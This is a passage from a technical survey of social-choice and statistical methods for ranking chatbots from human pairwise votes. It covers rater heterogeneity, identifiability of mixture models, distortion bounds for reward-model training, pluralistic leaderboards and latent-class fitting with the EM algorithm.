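Two answers per rater are enough to detect the disagreement in the 70/30 population, but not to determine which option has the higher average utility. Consider a population in which half the raters prefer A by 1.69 logits and half prefer B by 1.45. As in the 70/30 population, A wins 51.7% of votes and raters repeat their answers 71% of the time. But average utility is 0.12 logits higher for A in this population, while it is half a logit higher for B in the 70/30 population. A third vote from each rater would distinguish the two, because all three votes go to A for 30.4% of raters in the evenly divided population and 27.4% in the 70/30 population.

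Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many votes are enough in general. In their model, each chatbot has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user on each task. Within a context, meaning one user with one task, the user compares the same two chatbots *d* times. Each vote follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a known sensitivity β shared by all users. The aim is to rank the chatbots by average utility when the smallest gap between any two averages is Δ.

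The obvious method is biased. It estimates the gap in each context by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over contexts. If the true gap in a context is 1, the estimate can fall below 1 but never above it, so it is too low on average, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of votes per context. Adding contexts does not reduce the bias. To bring it below Δ, $d$ must grow in proportion to 1/Δ².

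Removing the limits creates a different problem, because a user who picks A every time gets an infinite estimate. Aiyer and Shao instead replace the estimated log-odds with a difference of harmonic numbers. If A wins *W* of the *d* votes, the estimate of the gap is

$$\frac1\beta\left(H_W-H_{d-W}\right),\qquad H_k=1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1k,\qquad H_0=0 .$$

With β equal to 1, a user who picks A five times out of five gets an estimate of 2.28. If *p* is the user's chance of picking A, the expected value of the estimate is

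$$\frac1\beta\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k} .$$

The true gap is the infinite version of the same sum. The omitted terms shrink exponentially as *d* grows, so the number of votes needed per context grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ).

The correction works slowly on the 70/30 population. With one vote per rater, A leads, as it does in the pooled votes. A second vote multiplies A's estimated lead by 1.5. With five votes per rater, B leads by 0.003 logits, and with ten it leads by 0.13, well short of the true 0.5. The raters who prefer B pick it 98% of the time, so each extra vote shrinks their missing terms by only about 2%. If no rater's gap exceeded 1 logit, each extra vote would shrink the missing terms by at least 27%. The logarithm therefore leaves out a constant that grows quickly with the strength of the strongest preferences.

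No method can improve on the logarithm. The chance that a user picks A exactly *w* times in *d* votes is a polynomial in *p* of degree *d*. However many users there are, *d* votes from each can therefore identify only the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p* to the power *d*. Average utility depends on the average of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is not a polynomial. Aiyer and Shao show that for every *d* there are two populations that match on all *d* averages but rank two chatbots in opposite orders. The evenly divided population above and the 70/30 one are such a pair for *d* = 2. As *d* increases, polynomials approximate the log-odds better, and the largest difference in average utility that the votes can fail to detect shrinks exponentially.

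Aiyer and Shao also found a way to ask most users only once or twice. The term *pᵏ* is the chance that A wins *k* votes in a row, so unbroken runs of votes can estimate it. Their method draws a random number of votes for each context, usually small, and gives the rare long runs extra weight to compensate. The maximum number of votes per context still grows with log(1/Δ), but the average stays constant. The number of contexts must still grow in proportion to 1/Δ², as for any ordinary average.

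The simulated population used to test the methods was designed to be difficult. In about a third of contexts, one chatbot's utility was higher than another's by the full range of the scale. In the rest, the other's was higher by about half the range, so the difference in average utility was tiny. The table gives the smallest number of votes per context, among those tested, that produced the right ranking with unlimited contexts.

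| Smallest gap Δ | Simple averaging | Harmonic correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 |

A single vote was enough at the larger gaps, and also at a gap of 0.015 when at least 30% of contexts came from users who shared the average preferences.

For a more realistic case, they took a public set of about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, sorted the prompts into 30 clusters and fitted Bradley-Terry scores within each. They then simulated votes on five of the chatbots. When each cluster had its actual share of the prompts, one vote per context gave the right ranking. Problems appeared only when they reweighted the clusters almost as unfavorably as possible without changing any cluster's share by more than a factor of five. Simple averaging then needed 96 votes per context, while the harmonic correction needed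 4.

This is mildly reassuring about differences between prompts, but it is weak evidence about differences between people. Everyone in a cluster had the same preferences, and the researchers set the chatbots' average utilities. Ranking closely matched chatbots also took many votes in the simulation. In the unfavorable case, with 32 votes in each context, the harmonic correction recovered the full order in 60% of runs with 100,000 contexts and in 99.95% with a million contexts, or 32 million votes.

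### Memory and one-off prompts

These results require a rater to answer the same question twice, with only the rater's tastes linking the two answers. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Suppose that 43% of second answers simply copy the first in the population where everyone prefers A by 0.069 logits. Raters would then repeat themselves 71% of the time, as in the 70/30 population, and the test would indicate strong disagreement where there is none. This problem doesn't arise for Saravanan and colleagues or for Aiyer and Shao, because their simulated raters have no memory. A longer wait between the questions would help people forget, but it would also give their tastes more time to change, which makes disagreement look smaller than it is.

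On a public leaderboard, the more basic difficulty is that the same person hardly ever votes on the same pair twice. If Chatbot Arena drew pairs evenly from fifty chatbots, only about one in 400 visitors who cast three votes, which is more than the average, would see the same pair twice, and probably with a different prompt.

A site could arrange repeats by having both chatbots write new answers to an old prompt, so that the visitor could not simply recognize the text they chose before. Differences between the old and new answers would add noise, however. The site could also link a visitor's votes on different prompts. The covariance between two such votes on the same pair of chatbots measures the disagreement that carries over across prompts. It would not capture the disagreement of a visitor who consistently prefers one chatbot for code and the other for essays, but a single overall ranking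 could not serve that visitor well anyway.

### Two hidden groups in anonymous votes

With many options, an analyst might try to find groups of raters from how the pooled win rates of different pairs relate to each other, even without repeated votes. This requires a mixture model with a fixed number of latent classes (hidden types of rater).

Suppose there are two classes of raters and *n* options. Each class has *n* − 1 free scores, because adding a constant to all of its scores doesn't change its win rates. The share of raters in one class is also unknown, so there are 2*n* − 1 unknowns. Each pair of options has one pooled win rate, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 equations.

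| Options | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 19 | 45 |

With four options or fewer there are too few equations. Five options give enough equations, but these aren't linear, so they might still have several solutions. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that with five or more options there is almost always exactly one solution, apart from swapping the labels of the two classes. They rewrote the win rates as polynomial equations and used computer algebra to count the solutions for one set of scores on five options. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends that count to almost every other set of scores. Each further option adds linear equations for its two new scores, and these generally have a single solution.

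Here, "almost" allows exceptions that have zero volume among all possible populations. Fang and colleagues call this generic identifiability, to distinguish it from strict identifiability, which requires a unique solution for every possible population. A population picked at random would be an exception with probability zero, just as a random point on a map almost never lies exactly on the equator.

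The exceptions are easy to describe, though, and some look like plausible populations. Suppose 60% of raters have one set of scores and 40% have exactly the opposite scores. If *s* is the chance that a rater in the majority picks A over B, then A's pooled win rate is

$$0.6\,s+0.4\,(1-s)=0.4+0.2\,s=0.2\,s+0.8\times\tfrac12 .$$

The right-hand side is the win rate in a population where 20% of raters have the majority's scores and 80% are indifferent. The two populations produce the same anonymous votes on every pair, however many options there are. Real camps are unlikely to be exact opposites, but if they are nearly so, recovering them may take an impractical number of votes.

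### Three-way choices and full rankings

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, seem to contradict the result for two classes. They prove that one pairwise vote per rater cannot identify the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many raters. They also show that the whole distribution becomes identifiable if each rater instead picks the best of three options.

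Their proof of the negative result uses a population in which half the raters have one set of tastes and half have the opposite, so every comparison splits 50-50. For two classes, this is one of the exceptions that Zhang and colleagues allow. But Chidambaram and colleagues place no limit on the number of classes, which makes the failure much more widespread. Two raters with opposite tastes together split 50-50 on every comparison, as two indifferent raters would, so replacing such a pair with indifferent raters doesn't change any pooled win rate. If tastes vary smoothly across a population, there will usually be many of these pairs.

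Asking each rater to pick one favorite from three options can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, even when every pairwise vote splits evenly. In the previous section's example, half the raters score the options 1, 2 and 3 and the other half score them 3, 2 and 1, so every pairwise vote is an even split. If each rater picks a favorite from all three, with probabilities proportional to the Bradley-Terry strengths, the first and third options get 38% each and the second gets 24%. Indifferent raters would pick each option a third of the time.

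The positive theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper, has demanding conditions. Each rater's score for a response must be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance or style, and only the weights may differ between raters. The features must vary continuously across responses, over a range that includes zero. Raters' weights must be unrelated to which responses they see, and extreme weights must be rare enough. A leaderboard of fifty fixed chatbots with no measured features doesn't meet these conditions. A dataset of varied responses might come closer, if a short list of known features accounted for people's choices.

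For a fixed list of options, the relevant results concern the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. A rater picks a favorite with probability proportional to its strength, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) assume that every rater ranks all the options and prove that two classes are strictly identifiable with four or more options. In general, *k* classes are not strictly identifiable with 2*k* − 1 options or fewer. With six or more options, generic identifiability holds for many more classes, up to 24 with ten options.

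Zhao and colleagues apply this to an earlier analysis that fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates. Strict identifiability fails because four blocs would need at least eight candidates, and their result for generic identifiability requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the ballots equally well. They don't know whether such a set exists, but argue that anyone interpreting the blocs should check.

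Raters don't have to rank every option. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, found that rankings of four options at a time strictly identify two classes, as does a top three from each rater or a mix of top twos and pairwise votes. Pairwise votes alone do not, and neither do rankings of three options at a time.

The results are consistent once we compare what each of them assumes.

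| Result | Each rater gives | Assumed population | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One pairwise vote | Exactly two classes, at least five options | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One pairwise vote | Any distribution of feature weights | No |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | The best of three | Any distribution of feature weights that meets their conditions | Yes |
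| Zhao and Xia | A ranking of three options | Exactly two classes | Not strictly |
| Zhao and Xia | A ranking of four options | Exactly two classes | Yes, strictly |
| Zhao and colleagues | A ranking of all options | Exactly two classes, at least four options | Yes, strictly |

The claim that three-way choices are necessary therefore depends on allowing any distribution of tastes, while the claim that pairwise votes are enough assumes exactly two classes.

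Longer rankings help because they link several judgments by one person. A ranking of four options settles six pairs at once, so the rater has no earlier answer to remember. But a passing mood can affect the whole ranking. Someone who wants short answers today may put all the short ones on top and do the opposite tomorrow, and a mixture model would treat the mood as a stable taste.

### Why exactly two classes is a fragile assumption

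The theorem on anonymous pairwise votes guarantees a unique answer only among populations with two classes. With three classes, five options give 10 equations for 14 unknowns, and at least seven options are needed to have as many equations as unknowns. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to extend to more classes in principle, but they prove nothing beyond two. A two-class fit also returns two classes whether or not they exist. With many options, an analyst can test the fit, because fifty chatbots give 1,225 win rates for 99 unknowns. Passing the test would not rule out a continuous range of tastes that produces nearly the same win rates.

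The theorem also holds only if each class follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In that case, the only sign of two classes in anonymous votes is that the pooled odds don't multiply as they would under a single set of scores. In the previous section's example, where half the raters score three options 1, 2 and 3 and the other half score them 1, 2 and 4, this discrepancy changed one win rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

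The Bradley-Terry formula can also misfit when all raters agree but their votes follow Thurstone's bell curve. If A beats B 69.1% of the time and B beats C equally often, then under Thurstone's curve A beats C 84.1% of the time, while Bradley-Terry predicts 83.4%. This misfit is more than three times as large as the one from the two real classes and goes in the opposite direction, so it could hide them completely. Bradley found that the two curves give very similar results in practice, so ordinary data will seldom show which is right.

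The classes in a correct two-class fit may be two kinds of prompt rather than two groups of people. If everyone prefers one chatbot for code and another for essays, the pooled votes are a mixture of two sets of scores, weighted by how common each kind of prompt is. The same mixture would arise if programmers preferred one chatbot for everything and essayists preferred the other. Records of the prompts would help to separate the two cases, as would knowing which votes came from the same person.

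## Mathematical bounds on how badly a pooled ranking can serve its raters

A ranking pooled from anonymous votes can fail to put the option with the highest average utility first, however many votes it uses. Researchers have proved bounds on how badly such a ranking can serve raters by two standards. One is the average utility the ranking gives raters, and the other is whether every large group has an option it likes near the top.

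### Distortion

Distortion, a term from the theory of voting, measures the average utility lost by choosing from votes alone. In the version that Gölz and colleagues apply to chatbots, every rater values every option somewhere between 0 and 1. A rater who values one option more than another by a gap *g* picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta g})$. The number β is the same for all raters and equals the largest gap anyone can have, measured in logits. The distortion of a method is then

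$$\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{highest average utility of any option}}{\text{average utility of what the method picks}},$$

given unlimited votes. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that raters may get only half of what they could have had.

If each rater casts one vote and the list of options is long, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} .$$

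The last two columns of the table give limits on the worst case for a method that picks the option with the highest Borda score.

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, *D*(β) | Borda worst case, at least | Borda worst case, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

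The bound grows with β because raters who nearly always pick their favorite give little sign of how much they prefer it.

The proof uses a population whose votes contain no information at all. Take β = 5, and let 19.9% of raters value one special option at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The small group picks the special option 99.3% of the time. The majority only mildly prefers its rivals, so its members still pick the special option 37.8% of the time. Its share of the votes against any rival is

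$$0.199\times 0.993+0.801\times 0.378=0.500 .$$

The other pairs split evenly too, because each rater values those options equally. With every pair at 50-50, no method can do better than a random pick at finding the special option. That option has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, so a wrong pick gives raters 40% of the utility they could have had, a ratio of 2.48. Making the majority's preference weaker, and the minority smaller to match, raises the ratio to the limit of 2.53. The list must be long because a random pick is more likely to be right on a short one. With two options, it is right half the time and the ratio falls to 1.43.

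Collecting several votes from each rater could reveal the special option, since the people who pick it over one rival would also pick it over the others. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for any method that never elects an option that loses to every rival head to head. If the majority's preference is slightly stronger than in the example, the special option narrowly loses every contest but still has by far the highest average utility. A method that follows this seemingly sensible rule therefore gives raters less than half of the achievable average utility.

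### Borda scores and maximal lotteries

The upper bounds come from the two straight lines that enclose the Bradley-Terry curve. Write $p_{xy}$ for the pooled win rate of option *x* over option *y*, and $\bar u_x$ for the average utility of *x*. The lines give

$$p_{xy}-\tfrac12\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{4}\left(\bar u_x-\frac{\bar u_y}{D(\beta)}\right).$$

If *x* wins at least half of its votes against *y*, the left side is at least zero, so $\bar u_y$ is at most *D*(β) times $\bar u_x$. An option that beats or ties every rival therefore has the best possible guarantee.

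When the pooled votes form a cycle, there may be no such option. A maximal lottery instead picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no option wins more than half of its votes on average against the lottery's picks. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle with equal margins, each option has a one-third chance. The lottery is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each propose an option and the payoff is the margin of victory. The best option can't beat the lottery on average, so the inequality applies again and the lottery's distortion is *D*(β). Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the same kind of equilibrium.

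Borda scores have a weaker guarantee. The option with the highest Borda score does well against the average opponent, but it may lose to the option with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, once for each option's record against the average opponent, so their upper bound is *D*(β) squared. The true worst case lies between the two Borda columns in the table. The same range applies to the top option on a Bradley-Terry leaderboard that draws both options in a pair independently, since its scores follow the Borda order. Gölz and colleagues warn that the loss could be unbounded under some designs that choose the two options together, as Chatbot Arena does.

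A rule with a better worst case can still give a worse result in some cases. In the coffee office with two fixed camps, dark beats both rivals, so a maximal lottery always picks dark, while the Bradley-Terry fit ranks mild first. Mild has the higher average utility under the first set of values given for that office, and dark does under the second.

### Training that stays close to a starting model

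Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually penalise it for moving far from where it started, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The fair benchmark is then the best language model within the same distance. Nash learning's guarantee of *D*(β) still holds under this limit, but Gölz and colleagues prove that ordinary reward-model training can do exponentially worse as β grows.

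The proof builds on the case in which option C dominates the comparisons and the fit wrongly ranks B above A. Suppose the starting model hardly ever produces C, and the limit on how far training can move the model prevents that from changing. That leaves A and B, and the trained model produces B. With the group sizes used in the proof, A's average utility is about 3 times B's at β = 5 and about 220 times B's at β = 10.

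The second figure depends on an unusual dataset. At β = 10, A and B would each make up fewer than one in 88,000 of the responses offered for comparison, although the starting model produces almost nothing else. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. For training that clips extreme reward scores, they find that in a representative case distortion grows roughly as β times *B*, where *B* limits the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. If the two frequencies match, distortion grows in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. In their lay summary, they call the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

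Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers, and the newer one largely removes the alarming part of the older one. It also suggests collecting votes on responses that the starting model produces, as a precaution. A loss proportional to β remains under any training method because it comes from the votes.

### A guarantee for every group

A ranking can have high average utility and still serve one group badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore examines how the loss differs between participants or groups, while Gölz and colleagues measure the total loss.

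*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of *D*(β) to every group on a list at once. Its method gives different answers to different users, which is possible when a chatbot knows something about the person using it. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning on each. Overlapping groups are harder, because someone who is young, a parent and a coffee expert belongs to three groups but can receive only one answer. Treating every combination as its own group could turn 20 groups into about a million.

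The method instead keeps a lottery over answers and a weight for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for all the groups they belong to. Each new vote shifts those lotteries towards the winner and raises the weight of any lottery that would have done better than the mixture. With enough votes, no fixed lottery beats the method by a noticeable margin within any listed group. The inequality above then guarantees each group at least 1/*D*(β) of the average utility its best fixed lottery would provide. One vote per rater is enough, and the number of raters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more. If the members of a group share a favorite, the group's distortion approaches 1.

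These results require listing the groups beforehand and knowing who belongs to each. They also don't produce a single ranking, so a leaderboard that shows everybody the same order can't use them directly.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Distortion among a site's actual raters may be far below the worst-case bound. Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one vote per person. They looked at six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. At β = 4, where the theoretical bound is 2.07, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.09 under their method and 1.27 under Nash learning.

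They also tried votes that always followed the ratings. The bound is infinite in that case, but the figures were 1.08 and 1.28. Serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so the worst-served group would have done better with a random coffee than with Nash learning, even though Nash learning improved the population average.

These figures suggest that the losses are small, but the experiment kept every method fairly close to serving the four coffees equally. The same constraint applied to the benchmark, which limited how much anyone could gain or lose. Chatbot answers can also differ more than coffees do, since some are wrong or offensive.

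To choose a plausible value of β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a rater would pick the worst possible option over the best 1% of the time. This gives β of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. A bound of 2.34 still allows a loss of 57% of the achievable average.

Such percentages depend on where we set the zero point of utility. In the example with β = 5, suppose each rater gets an extra 1 unit of utility from having any chatbot at all. The votes stay the same, but the averages become 1.199 and 1.080, and their ratio drops from 2.48 to 1.11. The difference between them remains 0.119 units, or about 0.6 logits. We can infer only differences in utility from votes, so a distortion of 2.48 means that raters lose 60% of their utility only if the zero point is meaningful.

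### Comparing strength of preference between raters

All of these bounds also assume that raters share the same β. If each rater *i* has their own $\beta_i$, the chance that they pick *x* over *y* is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))}} .$$

Only the product of $\beta_i$ and the utility gap affects the votes. A rater with a $\beta_i$ of 2 and a gap of 1 votes exactly like a rater with a $\beta_i$ of 4 and a gap of one half. Repeated votes from one person can determine the product to any precision, but not the two factors separately, so they identify each rater's utilities only up to that rater's noise scale. This problem remains even when a site has as many votes per rater as it would otherwise need to rank by average utility.

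This can reverse a ranking. In the population where 70% of raters prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 4, B leads by half a logit on average. Now suppose that the minority votes twice as consistently as the majority for the same strength of feeling. Its 4 logits are then worth 2 of the majority's, and the average gap becomes

$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 2=0.1$$

in favor of A.

The usual case for adding up utilities doesn't settle what units to measure them in. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases that case on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals' and society's preferences over gambles satisfy standard axioms of rational choice. If society also treats people symmetrically, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then it must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. But doubling all of a person's utilities gives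 numbers that describe their choices among gambles equally well, so symmetric treatment has no clear meaning until someone fixes the units. Harsanyi's utilities also come from choices between gambles, while how consistently someone picks one chatbot answer over another may measure something else.

One way to fix the units is to rescale each rater's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. This prevents a decisive rater from counting for more than a hesitant one. It also gives a rater who sees little difference between the answers as much influence as one who cares a great deal, and votes can't show whether that is fair.

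### Averages and the worst-off group

If we accept a common noise scale, we still have to decide whether to maximize the average or protect whoever does worst. Shirali and colleagues defend the average because adding a constant to all of one rater's scores changes no votes, so it should not change the ranking. Consider a rule *f* that takes all the raters' scores for one option, written as a list *r*, and returns one number for ranking that option. They argue that the rule must respond only to differences between the lists. For any list of constants *c*,

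$$f(r_2+c)-f(r_1+c)=\psi(r_2-r_1)$$

for some function ψ. Setting $c=-r_1$ gives $f(r)=f(0)+\psi(r)$, and substituting this back gives $\psi(r+\Delta)=\psi(r)+\psi(\Delta)$. If *f* is continuous or monotone, only a linear ψ satisfies this equation. The rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the raters' scores plus a constant. (The cube of an average would also pass the test, but it puts options in the same order as the average does.)

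The table shows how a rule that maximizes the lowest score fails.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rater 2 after adding 5 | 6 | 8 |

At first, the lowest score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks B. After the change, the lowest score is 5 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks A, although rater 2 would vote as before. A has the higher average both times.

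The result covers only rules that judge an option by its own scores, so it leaves open other ways of protecting the worst-off rater. A developer could instead minimize the largest regret, where a rater's regret is how far their score for an option falls below their score for their favorite. Option A leaves rater 2 with a regret of 2, and option B leaves rater 1 with a regret of 3, so this rule picks A before and after the change. Chidambaram and colleagues use a version of worst-case regret in their own training method. But regret depends on which options are on the list. If a third option that rater 1 scores 0 and rater 2 scores 8 is added to the original scores, the largest regret is 7 for A and 5 for B, so B moves ahead of A.

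Extending the argument for affine rules one step further also undermines averages. Doubling all of one rater's scores and halving their β would not change any votes. If a rule must ignore that change as well, the only weighted sums left are those that follow a single rater. Shirali and colleagues avoid this because their model gives all raters the same noise scale. Averaging needs this assumption about people as much as protecting the worst-off does.

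The case for equal weights therefore rests mostly on ethics. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. A weighted sum allows this if someone can identify those people in advance, but it can't give priority to whichever group turns out to fare worst.

### Two populations with the same pairwise results

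A standard based on each rater's order of preference avoids comparing how strongly raters feel. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues observe in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that people may use a leaderboard to find a few chatbots worth trying. The leaderboard then serves them well if each person can find something they like near the top.

They describe two populations that vote on six chatbots, A to F. In the first, 60% of raters rank them ABCDEF and 40% rank them in reverse, FEDCBA. In the second, each of these rankings belongs to 10% of raters:

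ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB.

In both populations, the chatbot that comes earlier in the alphabet wins exactly 60% of the votes on every pair, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the chatbots A to F. The top three, A, B and C, include every rater's favorite in the second population, but 40% of raters in the first rank those three last.

No rule that uses only pooled win rates can treat these populations differently. Two linked votes from each rater would distinguish them, because everyone who prefers F to A in the first population also prefers E to B, while nobody who prefers F to A in the second does.

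### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues formalize fair representation as a condition called local stability. A list of *k* options is locally stable if, for every option left out, at most 1/*k* of raters prefer it to everything on the list. A ranking is stable if its top *k* options are locally stable for every *k*.

In the first population, 40% of raters prefer F to all of A, B and C, which exceeds the one third allowed for a list of three. Replacing C with F fixes the problem. The condition becomes stricter as the list grows, because a longer list has room for smaller groups. A list of one always satisfies it, so it can't be used to decide which option should come first. It is useful for a leaderboard whose readers try several chatbots, but not for a developer choosing which single answer to train a chatbot to give.

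Their algorithm fills the list in rounds. It first finds a lottery over short lists that represents the current raters well, then picks the list from that lottery that leaves the fewest raters unsatisfied. A rater counts as satisfied if, at least roughly a quarter of the time, their favorite on the chosen list is at least as good as their favorite on a list drawn at random from the lottery. The algorithm then sets the satisfied raters aside and repeats the process for the rest. Each round adds about half as many options as the one before, but the number of unsatisfied raters falls to about a quarter of its previous size, so later rounds can serve the remaining groups with fewer places.

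The finished list has an approximation factor slightly above 16, meaning that if it contains *k* options, no more than about 16/*k* of raters prefer any one excluded option to the whole list. This guarantee is empty for lists of up to 16 options, such as a top five, because 16/*k* is then at least 100%. Turning the lists into a full ranking multiplies the factor by four. The proof shows that the factor doesn't grow with the number of options being ranked.

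The simulations are more relevant to lists of that length. Haghtalab and colleagues took about 140,000 votes from LMArena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, and kept the 20 highest-ranked chatbots. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest categories of prompt and treated each category as a type of rater. They then simulated raters whose rankings were scattered around the one for their type. With little scatter, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the stability test for its top four and top five. More than a quarter of simulated raters preferred the same excluded chatbot to all of the top four. With moderate scatter, only the top five failed. With wide scatter, no list failed, because no large group of raters agreed on which chatbot was missing. Rankings from the new methods passed in every case.

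The simulation used real votes but partly assumed the groups. A visitor who asked for code and later for a poem would count as two types of rater. The result shows that differences between kinds of prompt are large enough to matter if they correspond to differences between people.

The algorithm also has to choose each rater's next pair based on their earlier answers, so it can't use votes that a site has already collected. It assumes that raters never contradict themselves. The number of votes it needs from each rater grows roughly in proportion to *k*, and faster for a tighter guarantee, but Chatbot Arena's users averaged fewer than three votes each.

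One stronger form of representation requires that a group with twice as many members get about twice as many places on the list. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that even unlimited rankings of *k* options at a time, each from a random rater, aren't always enough to determine whether a list of *k* options meets this standard.

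## Latent-class and mixture models fitted to psychometric data

Psychometrics is the measurement of tastes, attitudes and abilities. Psychometric studies often collect a dozen or more votes from each rater, far more than Chatbot Arena does, and record who the rater is. Statisticians have used such data to model differences between raters in three ways. A latent-class model sorts raters into a few hidden types, a random-effects model lets tastes vary continuously, and a tree divides raters by recorded traits such as age.

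### Latent classes

Croon and Luijkx (1993), in *Latent Structure Models for Ranking Data*, discuss extensions of the Bradley-Terry model in which each latent class has its own scores. If a share $w_c$ of raters belongs to class *c*, the probability of all the votes that one rater casts is

$$P(\text{one rater's votes})=\sum_{c} w_c\prod_{\text{votes}}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(u^{(c)}_{\text{winner}}-u^{(c)}_{\text{loser}}\right)}} .$$

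The product is inside the sum because all of a rater's votes come from the same class. If raters give rankings, the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking can replace the product. With one vote per rater, the product has a single factor and the formula gives only pooled win rates. These identify two classes under the narrow conditions described earlier.

### A rater's class after a few votes

Suppose two equally large classes disagree about A and B. One prefers A by 1 logit and picks it 73% of the time. The other prefers B by 1 logit and picks A 27% of the time. An analyst who knows this and sees one vote for A can be 73% sure that the rater belongs to the class that prefers A. Each further vote for A multiplies the odds by 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, and each vote for B divides them by the same number. After *a* votes for A and *b* votes for B, the probability is

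$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}} .$$

Three votes for A raise the probability that a rater belongs to the class favoring A to 95%. Two votes for A and one for B leave it at 73%, the same as after a single vote for A. Of raters who vote three times, 59% will split their votes two to one. Assigning each rater to the more likely class would be correct for 82% of raters after three votes and about 97% after fifteen.

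An analyst can estimate the classes precisely while being unsure which class each rater belongs to. With three votes from each of a million raters, the analyst could estimate the sizes and scores of these two classes almost exactly, but would still be only 73% sure which class most of the raters belong to.

### The EM algorithm

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the scores and the memberships together. The usual method is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

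1. Choose the number of classes and guess each one's size and scores.
2. Calculate the probability that each rater belongs to each class, as in the example above. This is the expectation step.
3. Set each class's size to the average of its membership probabilities, and refit its scores with each vote weighted by the probability that its rater belongs to the class. This is the maximisation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood hardly changes.

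In a simple example, 100 raters each choose between A and B three times. Twenty pick A every time, 30 pick it twice, 30 once and 20 never. If every rater were equally likely to pick A or B, about 25 would make the same choice all three times, but here 40 do. The fit starts with two equally sized classes that pick A 60% and 40% of the time. The expectation step gives the four groups of raters a 77%, 60%, 40% and 23% chance of belonging to the class that favors A. Refitting with these weights moves that class's rate from 60% to 63%. The next round moves it to 66%, and it settles at 72%, with the other class at 28%. These two classes reproduce the four counts exactly.

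If both classes start at 50%, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm stays there, because every rater is equally likely to belong to either class and refitting returns 50% for both. EM never lowers the likelihood, but it may stop at a local optimum, a point that is not the best overall. Analysts therefore run it from many starting points and keep the best result.

### Six classes in a European survey

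Francis, Dittrich and Hatzinger (2010), in *Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood*, used EM to fit mixture models to a 2001 survey in which 12,216 Europeans ranked six sources of scientific information by importance. They treated each ranking as 15 consistent pairwise votes, which allows 720 patterns instead of the 32,768 possible with unrestricted votes. They also let each source's score vary with the respondent's age and sex. They ran every model from fifty starting points and chose six classes.

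| Share of respondents | Typical preference |
|---|---|
| 29% | Television, then radio |
| 25% | Television, then newspapers at most ages |
| 18% | Scientific magazines and school or university |
| 14% | Television, with a different order after it |
| 7% | Television, with another order after it |
| 7% | School or university, then television |

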